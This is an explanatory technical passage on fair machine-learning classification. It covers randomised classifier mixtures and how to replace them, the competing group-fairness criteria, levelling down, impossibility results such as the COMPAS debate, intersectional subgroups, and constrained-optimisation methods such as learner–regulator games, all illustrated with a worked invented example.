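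Jain and colleagues also argue that a fixed rule repeats its mistakes on the same people. If three employers use the same screening software, an applicant it wrongly rejects loses all three jobs. If each employer instead gave her an independent even chance, the chance that all three rejected her would be one in eight. They note that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies buy hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue.

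Another reply is that a single classifier is often arbitrary too. Many classifiers may have nearly the same losses but disagree about individuals, so a person's outcome depends on which one the developer happened to train. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, in which such disagreement affected 44% of cases with linear models and 69% with decision trees.

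Limits on group losses may make models disagree more about individuals. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) show in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that methods which aim only at accuracy and group fairness can increase this disagreement. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) reports that the people whose outcomes a fairness method changes can differ from one training run to the next. But *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes work in which combining several models into one reduced the disagreement and kept the fairness gains.

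How arbitrary predictions are varies a lot between applications. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained 78 models on records from Catalan prisons, all with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for a random prisoner 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of prisoners. Most of the disputed cases were close to the cut-off.

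Singh and Castillo then compared ways to resolve the models' disagreements. Giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model assigned had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods they tried, which included picking a model at random for each prisoner. They defend this rule as giving the prisoner the benefit of the doubt. Among prisoners released in 2019, it wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for a single model trained for accuracy, but it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single model.

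The public doesn't share the philosophers' preference for lotteries. Meyer and colleagues asked survey participants what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. Random choice was the least popular of six options, and participants preferred to let a human expert decide. They also strongly opposed using one model and ignoring the other. The survey therefore counts against both using a mixture and the usual practice of deploying whichever classifier training produced.

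### Replacing a mixture with a single classifier

The decision-maker can try to keep the mixture's group losses without the lottery by approving everyone whom the mixture would approve with a probability above one half. Cotter and colleagues show that this can fail badly. If the mixture approves each applicant with a probability of 0.51, the new rule approves everybody.

Their alternative is hashing, which uses a fixed formula to turn each person's features into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. In the example, the classifier applies c1 if the number is below 0.5 and c2 otherwise. The same features always get the same answer. In a large group, each classifier still handles about half the cases, so the group losses barely change.

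Hashing works only if people's features differ. If many people have identical features and the mixture labels them at random, any fixed rule must treat them all alike, and Cotter and colleagues prove that no single classifier can then match the mixture on every possible measure. In their experiments, on six datasets with 24 limits each, the mixtures contained only three to five classifiers. The one-half rule matched the mixtures poorly on three datasets, while hashing came close on all six. On the law school data, replacing the mixture with the one-half rule changed the objective, a sum of four true positive rates, by 0.099 on new cases, while hashing changed it by 0.001.

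But hashing doesn't remove the original complaint, since a trivial difference between two files can send them to different classifiers. A spammer could beat a hashed filter by adding a space to each copy. Wu, Chen and Liu prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) that, in the worst case, hashing treats similar people almost as inconsistently as a separate coin toss for each person would.

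They also analyse a simpler method, which draws one threshold at random and approves everyone whose approval probability under the mixture is at least that high. Similar people then usually get the same decision, but the group losses match the mixture's only on average over the draw. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 or less approves everyone either classifier would approve, and a higher threshold approves only those both would approve. Either rule may break the limit on B.

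Some methods compromise between these two. Wu and colleagues use a hash that tends to give similar people the same number. Cotter and colleagues divide the cases into ordered bands and assign neighbouring cases within a band to the same classifier. Both compromises require someone to decide which people count as similar. Finer bands match the mixture's losses more closely but separate more neighbours.

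Even an ordinary cut-off treats some nearly identical people differently. Wu and colleagues show that no finite collection of fixed classifiers avoids this completely, unless they all give everyone the same answer. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) examines what happens when people can change their features to get a better result. Someone just below a fixed cut-off has to change their features to get the result that a nearly identical person just above it gets without changing anything. A suitably randomised cut-off can remove this unfairness.

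A decision-maker can also give up on matching the mixture. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) suggests fixing the multiplier at the value found in training and using the single classifier that is best at that value, even if it is a little less accurate or slightly breaks a limit. In the example, this gives either c1, which exceeds the limit of 0.35 by 0.05, or c2, which obeys it. Choosing c2 instead of the lottery raises errors from 170 to 180 per 1,000 decisions, with 20 more in group A and 10 fewer in group B.

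## Which objective and which limits should the decision-maker choose?

The achievable set contains every loss vector the decision-maker could have. Which one to prefer depends on what the decision-maker thinks the groups are owed, and each of the main answers corresponds to a particular f or g. In the table, ε is a small permitted gap, γ is a chosen ceiling, and m is the minimax value, which is the lowest achievable value of the largest group loss (0.30 in the invented example).

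| Proposal | Objective f | Constraint function g | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | average loss | largest gap in approval rates − ε | needs approval rates |
| Equalised odds | average loss | largest gap in false or true positive rates − ε | needs both error rates |
| Equal losses | average loss | largest gap in group losses − ε | c3, if ε = 0 |
| Bounded group loss | average loss | largest group loss − γ | half c1, half c2, if γ = 0.35 |
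| Minimax | largest group loss | none | c2 |
| Relaxed minimax | average loss | largest group loss − (m + slack) | half c1, half c2, if the slack is 0.05 |
| Lexicographic minimax | largest loss, then the second largest, and so on | none | c2 |
| Generalised Gini index | weighted sum of the losses, with most weight on the highest | none | c2, with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |

### Equal approval rates and equal error rates

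Demographic parity limits the gap between the groups' approval rates, regardless of who would repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or be required to accept equal proportions of each group, but hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

Agarwal and colleagues repeat two known objections to a limit that requires equal approval rates. A bank can meet the limit by choosing carefully among men and at random among women, as long as it approves the same share of each. The limit also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates. If 75% of women and 60% of men would repay, a bank that approved exactly those people would break the limit.

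Equalised odds avoids both problems. A perfect classifier satisfies it, because its false positive rate is 0 and its true positive rate is 1 in every group. A bank that chooses at random among women satisfies it only if its decisions about men have the same error rates. This limit reflects the view that people who would behave the same way should face the same risk of a wrong decision, whatever their group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, equalises only the true positive rates.

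Neither limit restricts how high or low the common rate can be. A bank that refuses every applicant meets both exactly, and only the objective, the average loss, penalizes it.

### Ceilings, the worst-off group and weighted sums

A bounded group loss reflects the view that every group is owed a good enough classifier, and that inequality below the ceiling γ doesn't matter. Philosophers call the corresponding view of justice sufficientarianism, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. The difficulty is justifying a particular value of γ.

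Minimax requires no such number. It corresponds to the maximin view, best known from the philosopher John Rawls, under which an inequality is acceptable if it benefits the worst-off. These theories are about how well people's lives go, but a group loss is only an error rate. Two groups with equal losses may be harmed very unequally if one mostly suffers missed diagnoses and the other mostly unnecessary tests.

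Relaxed minimax is a bounded group loss whose ceiling comes from the data. Diana and colleagues give two reasons for it. Several classifiers may share the minimax value, and choosing the one with the lowest average loss breaks the tie. A little slack may also greatly lower the average loss. In the example, a slack of 0.05 lowers it only from 0.18 to 0.17.

With three or more groups, minimax still depends only on the largest loss. Suppose three equally large groups have losses of (0.30, 0.28, 0.02) under a first classifier and (0.30, 0.22, 0.14) under a second. The largest loss is the same, so minimax doesn't distinguish them, and the average favours the first, 0.20 against 0.22. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) object in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* that a decision-maker who cares about the worst-off group has no reason to ignore the next worst-off. Their lexicographic minimax minimises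 the largest loss, then the second largest among the classifiers that achieve that minimum, and so on. Here it selects the second classifier.

This rule is very sensitive to small errors. In one of the paper's examples, one classifier has losses of (0.50, 0.50, 0) on three groups and another has (0.52, 0, 0.50). The first is the exact solution because only it reaches the minimax value of 0.50. But if the decision-maker slightly misjudges that value and allows 0.51, an even mix of the two becomes available, with losses of (0.51, 0.25, 0.25). This mix has the lowest second-largest loss, so the rule selects it, and the third-largest loss is 0.25 instead of 0. An arbitrarily small error can cause the same jump if the two classifiers' losses on the first group are close enough. The paper therefore uses a definition of an approximate solution that compares, at each step, only the classifiers allowed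 by the slack in earlier steps.

A limit on the second-largest loss is also not convex. The vectors (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) both have a second-largest loss of 0, but their midpoint has a second-largest loss of 0.2. The paper instead limits the sum of the two largest losses. This limit is convex and gives the same exact solutions once the largest loss is fixed.

The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same, so minimising it alone would select c3, whose losses are equal. Alabi and colleagues mention a more useful relative, the generalised Gini index, as an example of a convex objective. It is a weighted sum of the group losses, sorted from highest to lowest, with weights that never increase along the list. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.31 for c1, 0.255 for c2 and 0.40 for c3. With weights of 1 and 0 it becomes the minimax objective, and with equal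 weights it becomes the average of the group losses. It suits someone who thinks every group counts but the worse-off count for more.

### The levelling-down argument

Suppose some classifier gives every group the same loss e. A minimax classifier makes the largest group loss as small as possible, so its largest group loss is at most e. Therefore no group does worse under the minimax classifier than under the equal-loss one, and some may do better.

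In the example, requiring exact equality forces the decision-maker to choose c3, which has a loss of 0.40 for both groups. Minimax selects c2, which has a loss of 0.15 for A and 0.30 for B. Moving from c2 to c3 is levelling down, because it achieves equality by making both groups worse off.

A tolerance reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If the gap can be up to 0.10, the best choice is to draw c2 with probability 2/3 and c3 with probability 1/3. The losses are then 0.233 for A and 0.333 for B, both higher than under c2.

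The problem also shows up in the group weights. c3 has the lowest weighted loss only if A's weight is negative, at most −0.4 times B's, so the training routine must reward errors on group A. A ceiling never requires this, because it only adds to a group's weight.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why parity limits lead developers in this direction. A parity limit requires only that the groups' rates be equal, and developers then choose the most accurate classifier that meets it. Changing the classifier's least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such decisions. The most accurate way to close the gap is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they meet.

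They illustrate the harm with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains after they have flagged as many as they think acceptable, the developers can still close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. More white patients then go without follow-up care, and no Black patient benefits.

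### Evidence that equality costs everyone

The best-known early comparison of minimax with equal errors uses data on COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, including their scores and whether they reoffended within two years. Diana and colleagues trained new classifiers on 4,904 of these people, with each race and each sex as a group. Under minimax, group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325. Requiring equal errors raised every group's error to between 0.38 and 0.39.

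The groups with the highest errors also did worse under equality, by about six percentage points. But these are errors on the training data, so they are weak evidence about new defendants. Neither method could minimise the weighted loss exactly on this task, so some of the gap may come from imperfect training rather than from equality itself.

Their other comparison doesn't have this second weakness. It predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul with a linear model, for which exact minimisation is possible, and the groups were the four seasons. Requiring equal errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value and left those for the other two seasons unchanged. This is a pure case of levelling down, although seasons have no claim to fair treatment.

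Newer evidence on US census data supports the same conclusion. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran four prediction tasks, such as predicting income and employment, and adjusted the decision thresholds of each race and sex group to reach equalised odds. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination.

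Tomar attributes this to the method, which can use only pairs of error rates that every group can reach. The hardest group to predict therefore limits the error rates available to everyone. But the study compares equalised odds with ordinary training and doesn't test a minimax method. An auditor who limited lost accuracy to one point would also have rejected nearly all these classifiers. Only 1.7% of the cases in which the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap came within one point of the accuracy of ordinary training.

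*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta runs under a legal settlement to even out which groups see ads for opportunities such as housing. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs and showed the ads to fewer people, neither of which is a failure under the settlement's measures.

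### Rules that cannot reward levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers among both Black and white patients. This is a bounded group loss with a ceiling of 0.15 on each group's false negative rate. A developer can't meet it by finding fewer cancers in any group. The harm from meeting it falls mainly on healthy patients who get false alarms.

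Alternatively, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring both equal outcomes and that no group end up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down, but there may be no classifier that meets both requirements. In the example, ordinary training gives c1, with a loss of 0.10 for A. The only vector with equal losses gives A 0.40, so no classifier qualifies.

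Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, replace the parity limit with a penalty inside the objective. For two groups with shares p_A and p_B, one of their objectives comes to

f(ℓ) = average loss + κ × p_A × p_B × |ℓ_A − ℓ_B|

where κ lies between 0 and 1. In the example this is 0.16 + 0.048κ for c1 and 0.18 + 0.024κ for c2, so c2 wins once κ exceeds 0.83. For c3 it is always 0.40. While B has the higher loss, A's weight in the objective is 0.8 − 0.16κ, which stays positive, so harming A can never improve the result. That would change only if κ were above 5, and this is why the upper limit on κ matters.

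### Replies on behalf of equality

One reply is that equality matters in itself, so an equal state is better in at least one respect even if it benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that strict egalitarians, who think nothing else matters, are rare. Most egalitarians value other things too, so they could accept that c3 is fairer than c2 and still choose c2.

Equality can also justify a loss because of what it leads to. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, levelled down to hasten marriage rights for same-sex couples when they stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody until the courts had decided whether the state's marriage law was valid. Jackson, Mississippi, levelled down to resist desegregation when it closed all its public swimming pools after an order to desegregate them. Whether levelling down is defensible therefore depends partly on its purpose, and it is hard to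 think of a purpose like Benton County's for missing more cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers can rarely justify levelling down.

The argument is also weaker when the good is scarce. If a university has a fixed number of places, refusing more people from one group frees places for the others. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) considers the share of each group's members who are correctly selected. It proves that, outside degenerate cases, maximising the lowest share makes the shares equal. If they were unequal, the decision-maker could raise the lowest by shifting selections towards that group. If the same fraction of each group is qualified, the result also satisfies equal opportunity. Minimax and equality therefore conflict mainly over goods such as accurate diagnosis, where one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

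Another reply is that losses are measured against recorded outcomes, which can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. For example, some patient-triage systems have used health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. They underestimate the needs of minority patients, whose costs are lower partly because they get less care. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients in a group need extra help but only 45 of them are recorded as needing it. A classifier that copies the records has a recorded loss of 0 for this group and a true loss of 0.15. Measured on the recorded labels, it satisfies equalised odds and any ceiling on group losses, and it is optimal under the minimax objective.

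Demographic parity compares selection rates without using labels, so it would reveal a difference if the classifier selected 60 of every 100 patients in another group. This is an argument for using it when there is good reason to distrust the records. But the decision-maker can't tell from selection rates alone whether a gap comes from bad records or from a real difference in need, so they need outside evidence.

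Minimax also has a weakness when one group is very hard to predict. Suppose the example had a third group, C, whose outcomes are close to random, with a loss of 0.44 under c1 and 0.45 under c2. C has the largest loss under both classifiers, so minimax would now select c1, even though B's loss is 0.10 higher under c1 than under c2 and C's is only 0.01 lower. Approximate lexicographic minimax would select c2 again if it allowed a slack of 0.01 on the largest loss and then minimised the second largest. This is a sensible use of the method, but the choice of slack then determines which classifier is selected.

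Minimax also fails if the decision-maker applies it to one kind of error alone. Diana and colleagues note that a classifier that never predicts "yes" has a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it is a perfect minimax solution for false positives. The problem is meaningful only when the decision-maker minimizes overall error and puts a ceiling on the false positive rates. Lowering that ceiling then reduces accuracy.

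### Limits that contradict one another

ProPublica complained that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because the same proportion of people with that label in each group went on to reoffend. Both statements are correct, and Chouldechova shows why.

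Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV be the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Of N people, pN reoffend, and the classifier labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. Each correct label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

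FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups with different base rates, the false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 Broward County defendants, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV were 0.65 and FNR were 0.35 for both groups, the false positive rate would be 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

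Which of these differences matters depends on how the court uses the label. If the label adds twelve months to a sentence, then with these invented rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about 1.7 months more on average than white defendants who would not. Some courts use a risk score to decide who gets extra support. There, a false positive benefits the person who receives it, so the complaint would have to be different.

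Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. Calibration, the first of their three conditions, requires that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group, and likewise for every other score. The other two are balance conditions, which require the average score among people who reoffend to be the same in both groups, and likewise among people who don't.

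There is a short proof, close to the one that Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) give in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Call the two average scores x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p x + (1 − p) y

If x and y are the same in groups a and b, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b) (x − y)

So either the base rates are equal or x − y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x − y = 1 means that everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

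Neither calibration nor equal PPV fits the usual form of a limit on group losses, since the people labelled high risk are not a fixed group. But limits that do fit can also conflict. With equalised odds, every group has the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same FPR. The share of people labelled high risk is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so the gap in this share between two groups is

(p_a − p_b) (TPR − FPR)

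Adding demographic parity makes this gap zero. Unless the base rates are equal, TPR must then equal FPR, so the classifier picks out reoffenders no better than chance.

An algorithm's guarantee is then true but useless, because it compares the result with f*, the lowest objective value among classifiers that satisfy the limits. On Chouldechova's data, the best classifier that satisfies both of these limits labels nobody high risk and misclassifies 46% of defendants. An algorithm could return it and still meet its guarantee. If no classifier meets the limits, f* doesn't exist, so there is nothing to compare the result with.

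Tolerances help a great deal here. The base rates differ by 0.12, so if equalised odds holds exactly and the shares labelled high risk may differ by 0.05, TPR − FPR can be as high as 0.42, which leaves room for a useful classifier. Ceilings avoid these conflicts because the theorems are about equalities, but a set of ceilings may still be impossible to meet.

Matsui Smola and Smola extend the negative conclusion to every finite list of criteria. Each criterion in their theorem compares the average of some function of people's features, such as the classifier's decision, between two groups. If the groups' features have different distributions, some such comparison will come out unequal, however many others come out equal. For example, two groups may have the same mean and variance of income, while different shares of them earn above some amount.

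The theorem is correct, but it proves less about fairness than the paper suggests. It counts any difference in any average as unfair, including many that nobody would object to. It shows that passing a list of tests can't prove that two groups are alike. The paper also shows that, if the tests are well chosen, the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as the list grows.

### Harm that the named groups hide

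As the police test showed, a combination of named groups can fare worse than any of them, and limits on the named groups don't prevent this. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier approves all the Black men and white women and refuses all the Black women and white men. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for both. If the true labels are random, it also satisfies equal opportunity for both.

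A classifier can meet a ceiling on the loss of every race and every sex and still exceed it for some combinations of the two. For example, if the four combinations are equally large, losses of 0.40 for Black women and white men and 0 for Black men and white women give every race and every sex a loss of 0.20. If each combination has a loss of at most 0.20, so does each race and each sex, because the loss of a race or sex is a weighted average of the losses of its combinations.

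If each combination of attributes is its own group, the groups soon contain too few cases. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, which would leave six people in each if Chouldechova's defendants were spread evenly. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects the approach for these reasons.

Kearns and colleagues propose protecting every group that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes, such as each combination of race, sex and religion. This covers more than a few named groups but not every possible set of people. Like Khani and colleagues, they give small groups less weight. They do so by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. A limit on this product needs less data than a limit on the gap itself, but it hardly protects tiny groups.

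The remaining obstacle is computing time, because finding the worst-treated group among so many is as hard as a general learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case, even when simple rules define the groups. Ordinary learning methods still often work in practice. In an experiment on crime rates in US communities, Kearns and colleagues approximately equalised false positive rates across all the groups that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes can define, while keeping the classifiers useful.

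Limits on small combinations don't necessarily protect the larger groups, as *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) warns for cases where some combinations are sparse. Suppose there are 20 combinations, each with 5% of the population, and the limit on a group's gap times its share is 0.01. The ten combinations of women have approval rates 0.10 below the average, and the ten of men have rates 0.10 above it. Each combination's product is 0.005, which is within the limit, but the product for women as a whole is 0.05, five times the limit. The list should therefore include the broad groups as well as the combinations.

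In practice, fairness methods sometimes help a broad group while harming a combination of race and sex, but the raw frequency is misleading. Tomar looked at cases in which a method narrowed the gap for race or for sex by at least one point. In 69.9% of them, the gap between combinations widened or the accuracy of the worst-off combination fell. But two runs of ordinary training that differed only in their random seed, and therefore in the sampled data, produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Nearly all the difference came from the threshold method for equalised odds. Without that method, the figure was 46.9%, below the 55.0% produced by chance.

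## How is the best classifier within the limits found?

The three classifiers in the invented example have losses of (0.10, 0.40), (0.15, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.40) on groups A and B, so anyone can compare them by hand. But a neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and the decision-maker then usually has only a weighted-loss minimiser, a training routine that takes a weight for each group and returns a classifier with nearly the lowest weighted loss. This routine doesn't accept limits, so the standard methods translate the limits into weights. They differ mainly in how they search for the right weights. Their guarantees are strongest when f and g are convex and the decision-maker may randomise, because the task is then to minimise a convex function over a convex set.

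### A penalty for breaking the limit

The simplest translation adds a charge to the objective whenever a loss vector x breaks the limit:

h(x) = f(x) + G × max(0, g(x))

Alabi proves that this works if the charge G is large enough. Suppose that f is L-Lipschitz and that at least one classifier obeys the limit. Set

G = (α + L√K) / α

Then any classifier whose h is within α of the minimum has an objective value within α of f*, the best value achievable within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most α.

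To prove it, let x be the loss vector of such a classifier and x* the best achievable vector within the limit. There is no charge at x*, so h(x*) = f*, and the lowest value of h is at most f*. Therefore

f(x) + G × max(0, g(x)) ≤ f* + α

The charge is never negative, so f(x) ≤ f* + α. Rearranging the same inequality gives

G × max(0, g(x)) ≤ f* − f(x) + α ≤ L√K + α

The last step holds because two loss vectors in the cube are at most √K apart. Dividing by G gives g(x) ≤ α.

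Alabi states the lemma for the whole cube, which includes vectors that no classifier produces. The proof only requires x and x* to come from the same set, so the lemma also holds for the achievable set, which is the only set that training can search.

Suppose the decision-maker wants the lowest average loss, with a limit of 0.35 on each group's loss. The average loss is f = 0.8 ℓ_A + 0.2 ℓ_B, so L = √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.82. With α = 0.01, the formula gives G ≈ 118.

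This is far more than the example needs. The best answer is the even mix of c1 and c2, with an average loss of 0.17 and a multiplier of 0.2. If the decision-maker draws c2 with probability t and c1 otherwise, then up to t = 0.5

h = 0.16 + 0.02t + G × (0.05 − 0.10t)

This falls as t grows whenever G is above 0.2, so any such G puts the exact minimum at the even mix. A search that stops within α of the minimum needs a somewhat larger G. A vector that exceeds the limit by v has an average loss of at least 0.17 − 0.2v, so its h is at least 0.17 + (G − 0.2)v. If h is within 0.01 of the minimum, then v ≤ 0.01 / (G − 0.2), so G = 1.2 keeps v at or below 0.01. The decision-maker does not know the multiplier, which is 0.2 here, in advance, but the lemma's G depends only on α, L and K.

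A needlessly large penalty makes the search harder. With G = 118, an error of 0.001 in estimating B's loss changes h by 0.118, more than ten times α, when B is over the limit. Alabi points out that the limit must then be accurate to about α²/√K, which is 0.00007 here.

The slopes of h are the training weights. If B's loss is above 0.35, h rises by 0.8 per unit of A's loss and by about 118 per unit of B's, and a weighted-loss minimiser with these weights returns c2. If both groups are within the limit, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the minimiser returns c1. A search that repeatedly mixes in the latest classifier with a small probability therefore moves back and forth around the limit in smaller and smaller steps. Alabi's algorithm uses the slopes of f and g in this way and needs on the order of K⁴/α² calls to the weighted-loss minimiser.

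### A game between a learner and a regulator

Other methods start with small charges and raise them only where necessary. The usual way to describe them is a game. A learner chooses a classifier c, and a regulator chooses a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 for each limit. The learner tries to lower, and the regulator tries to raise, the quantity

F(c, λ) = f(ℓ(c)) + λ_1 × (excess over limit 1) + λ_2 × (excess over limit 2) + ...

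An excess is negative when the classifier is within the limit. Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a fixed number, here called M. If the classifier obeys every limit, the regulator's best reply is to set all the multipliers to zero. Otherwise, it is to put all of M on the limit with the largest excess. F is then f + M × max(0, g), which is the penalty function with M in place of G.

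In the example, neither player can gain by moving away from the even mix and a multiplier of 0.2 on B's limit. With that multiplier, c1 and c2 both score 0.17 and c3 scores more, so the learner cannot lower F. The even mix exactly meets the limit on B and is well within the limit on A, so the regulator cannot raise F either.

This balance exists only because the learner may randomise. If the learner had to announce a single classifier before the regulator replied, the best choice would be c2, with an average loss of 0.18. If the regulator had to announce the multipliers first, they could guarantee at most 0.17. The difference of 0.01 is the duality gap. When the learner may randomise, the result is 0.17 whichever of them goes first.

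### Why the average of all the rounds is the answer

The players can find the balance by playing many rounds. In each round, the learner picks the best classifier for the current multipliers, and the regulator then adjusts the multipliers. After the last round, the method returns a randomised classifier ĉ, which picks a round at random and applies the classifier from that round. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1996 why this works.

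Let V be the average of F over the rounds. The learner picked the best reply in every round, so choosing c*, the best classifier within the limits, every time would have given an average of at least V. Because c* obeys every limit, its charges are zero or negative, so that average is at most f*, and therefore V ≤ f*.

Suppose also that the regulator's rule has low regret, which means that no fixed choice of multipliers would have beaten it by more than a small ε per round. Then the average of F for any fixed λ is at most V + ε. Since f is convex, F(ĉ, λ) is no larger than this average, so

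F(ĉ, λ) ≤ f* + ε for every λ whose sum is at most M

Setting λ to zero gives f(ℓ(ĉ)) ≤ f* + ε. Putting all of M on the most violated limit shows that the excess is at most (1 + ε)/M if f lies between 0 and 1. These guarantees are of the same kind as those in the penalty lemma. They apply to the mixture of all rounds and may not hold for the classifier from any single round, including the last.

### The relaxed minimax method, run by hand

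Diana and colleagues use this game to minimise the average loss with a ceiling γ on every group's loss. Their relaxed minimax method has four steps:

1. Start with λ_k = 0 for every group.
2. Train a classifier with weight p_k + λ_k on group k, where p_k is the group's share of the cases.
3. Change each λ_k by η × (ℓ_k − γ), where η is the step size, and replace any negative result with zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and return the random draw from all T classifiers.

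Most training software takes a weight for each example, so step 2 has to convert group weights into example weights. A group's loss is an average over its members, so each member's example gets an equal share of the group's weight. With n cases in total, an example's weight is 1/n plus λ_k/n_k for every group k it belongs to, where n_k is the size of the group. The formula also works when groups overlap. For example, with 800 cases from A, 200 from B, λ_A = 0 and λ_B = 0.2, an example from A has weight 1/1,000 = 0.001, and one from B has weight 0.001 + 0.2/200 = 0.002, so a mistake about a member of B counts twice as much as one about a member of A. If the ceiling applies only to false positive rates, only examples whose true label is negative get the extra weight.

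The next table shows the method on the invented example, with γ = 0.35 and a step size of 1. Group A is always well within its limit, so λ_A stays at zero and A's weight stays at 0.8.

| Round | λ_B | Weight on B | Classifier | Excess on B | Average loss on B so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | c1 | +0.05 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | c1 | +0.05 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | c1 | +0.05 | 0.400 |
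| 4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | c1 | +0.05 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | c2 (tie) | −0.05 | 0.380 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.35 | c1 | +0.05 | 0.383 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.40 | c2 (tie) | −0.05 | 0.371 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.35 | c1 | +0.05 | 0.375 |

In round 5, A's weight is exactly twice B's, so c1 and c2 tie. The table shows the case where the routine returns c2. From then on, the method alternates between the two classifiers. After an even number of rounds T, the mixture's loss on B is 0.35 + 0.2/T, which is 0.36 after 20 rounds and 0.352 after 100. The average loss is 0.168 after 20 rounds, slightly below the correct 0.17 because the mixture is still a little over the limit.

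The remaining error comes entirely from the first four rounds. If the decision-maker ignores those rounds, the mixture is exactly even after every second round. But stopping at any round and using only the latest classifier gives either c1, which breaks the limit, or c2, which has a higher average loss than necessary.

### Minimax and exponentiated gradient

Diana and colleagues solve the pure minimax problem, which has no ceiling, with a different rule for the regulator. The weights start at the groups' shares, and after each round the regulator multiplies group k's weight by exp(η × ℓ_k), so groups with higher losses gain weight faster. In the example, A's weight starts at four times B's. With η = 1, the ratio falls to 2.96, 2.20 and 1.63 after the first three rounds, and each of these rounds returns c1. The ratio is then below 2, so every later round returns c2, and the mixture gets closer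 and closer to the correct answer, c2 alone.

The exponentiated-gradient method of Agarwal and colleagues applies the same kind of rule to limits. It keeps a score θ_k for each limit, which starts at zero, and each round has these steps:

1. Compute the multipliers λ_k = M × exp(θ_k) / (1 + exp(θ_1) + exp(θ_2) + ...).
2. Train a classifier that is the best reply to these multipliers.
3. Average the classifiers so far into a mixture, and average the multipliers so far.
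4. Work out how much either player could gain by abandoning these averages. If neither could gain more than a chosen amount ν, stop and return the mixture.
5. Otherwise add η × (excess over limit k) to each score and begin the next round.

The 1 in the denominator lets the multipliers sum to less than M, so they can all shrink towards zero if the limits are easy to meet. Step 4 requires a second training run in each round because the learner's possible gain depends on the best classifier for the averaged multipliers.

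Agarwal and colleagues prove that the returned mixture has an error within 2ν of the best and exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/M on the training data. If the weighted-loss minimiser is exact, a larger excess means that no mixture can meet the limits. The cap keeps the multipliers from rising for ever when the limits are impossible, so the method still stops.

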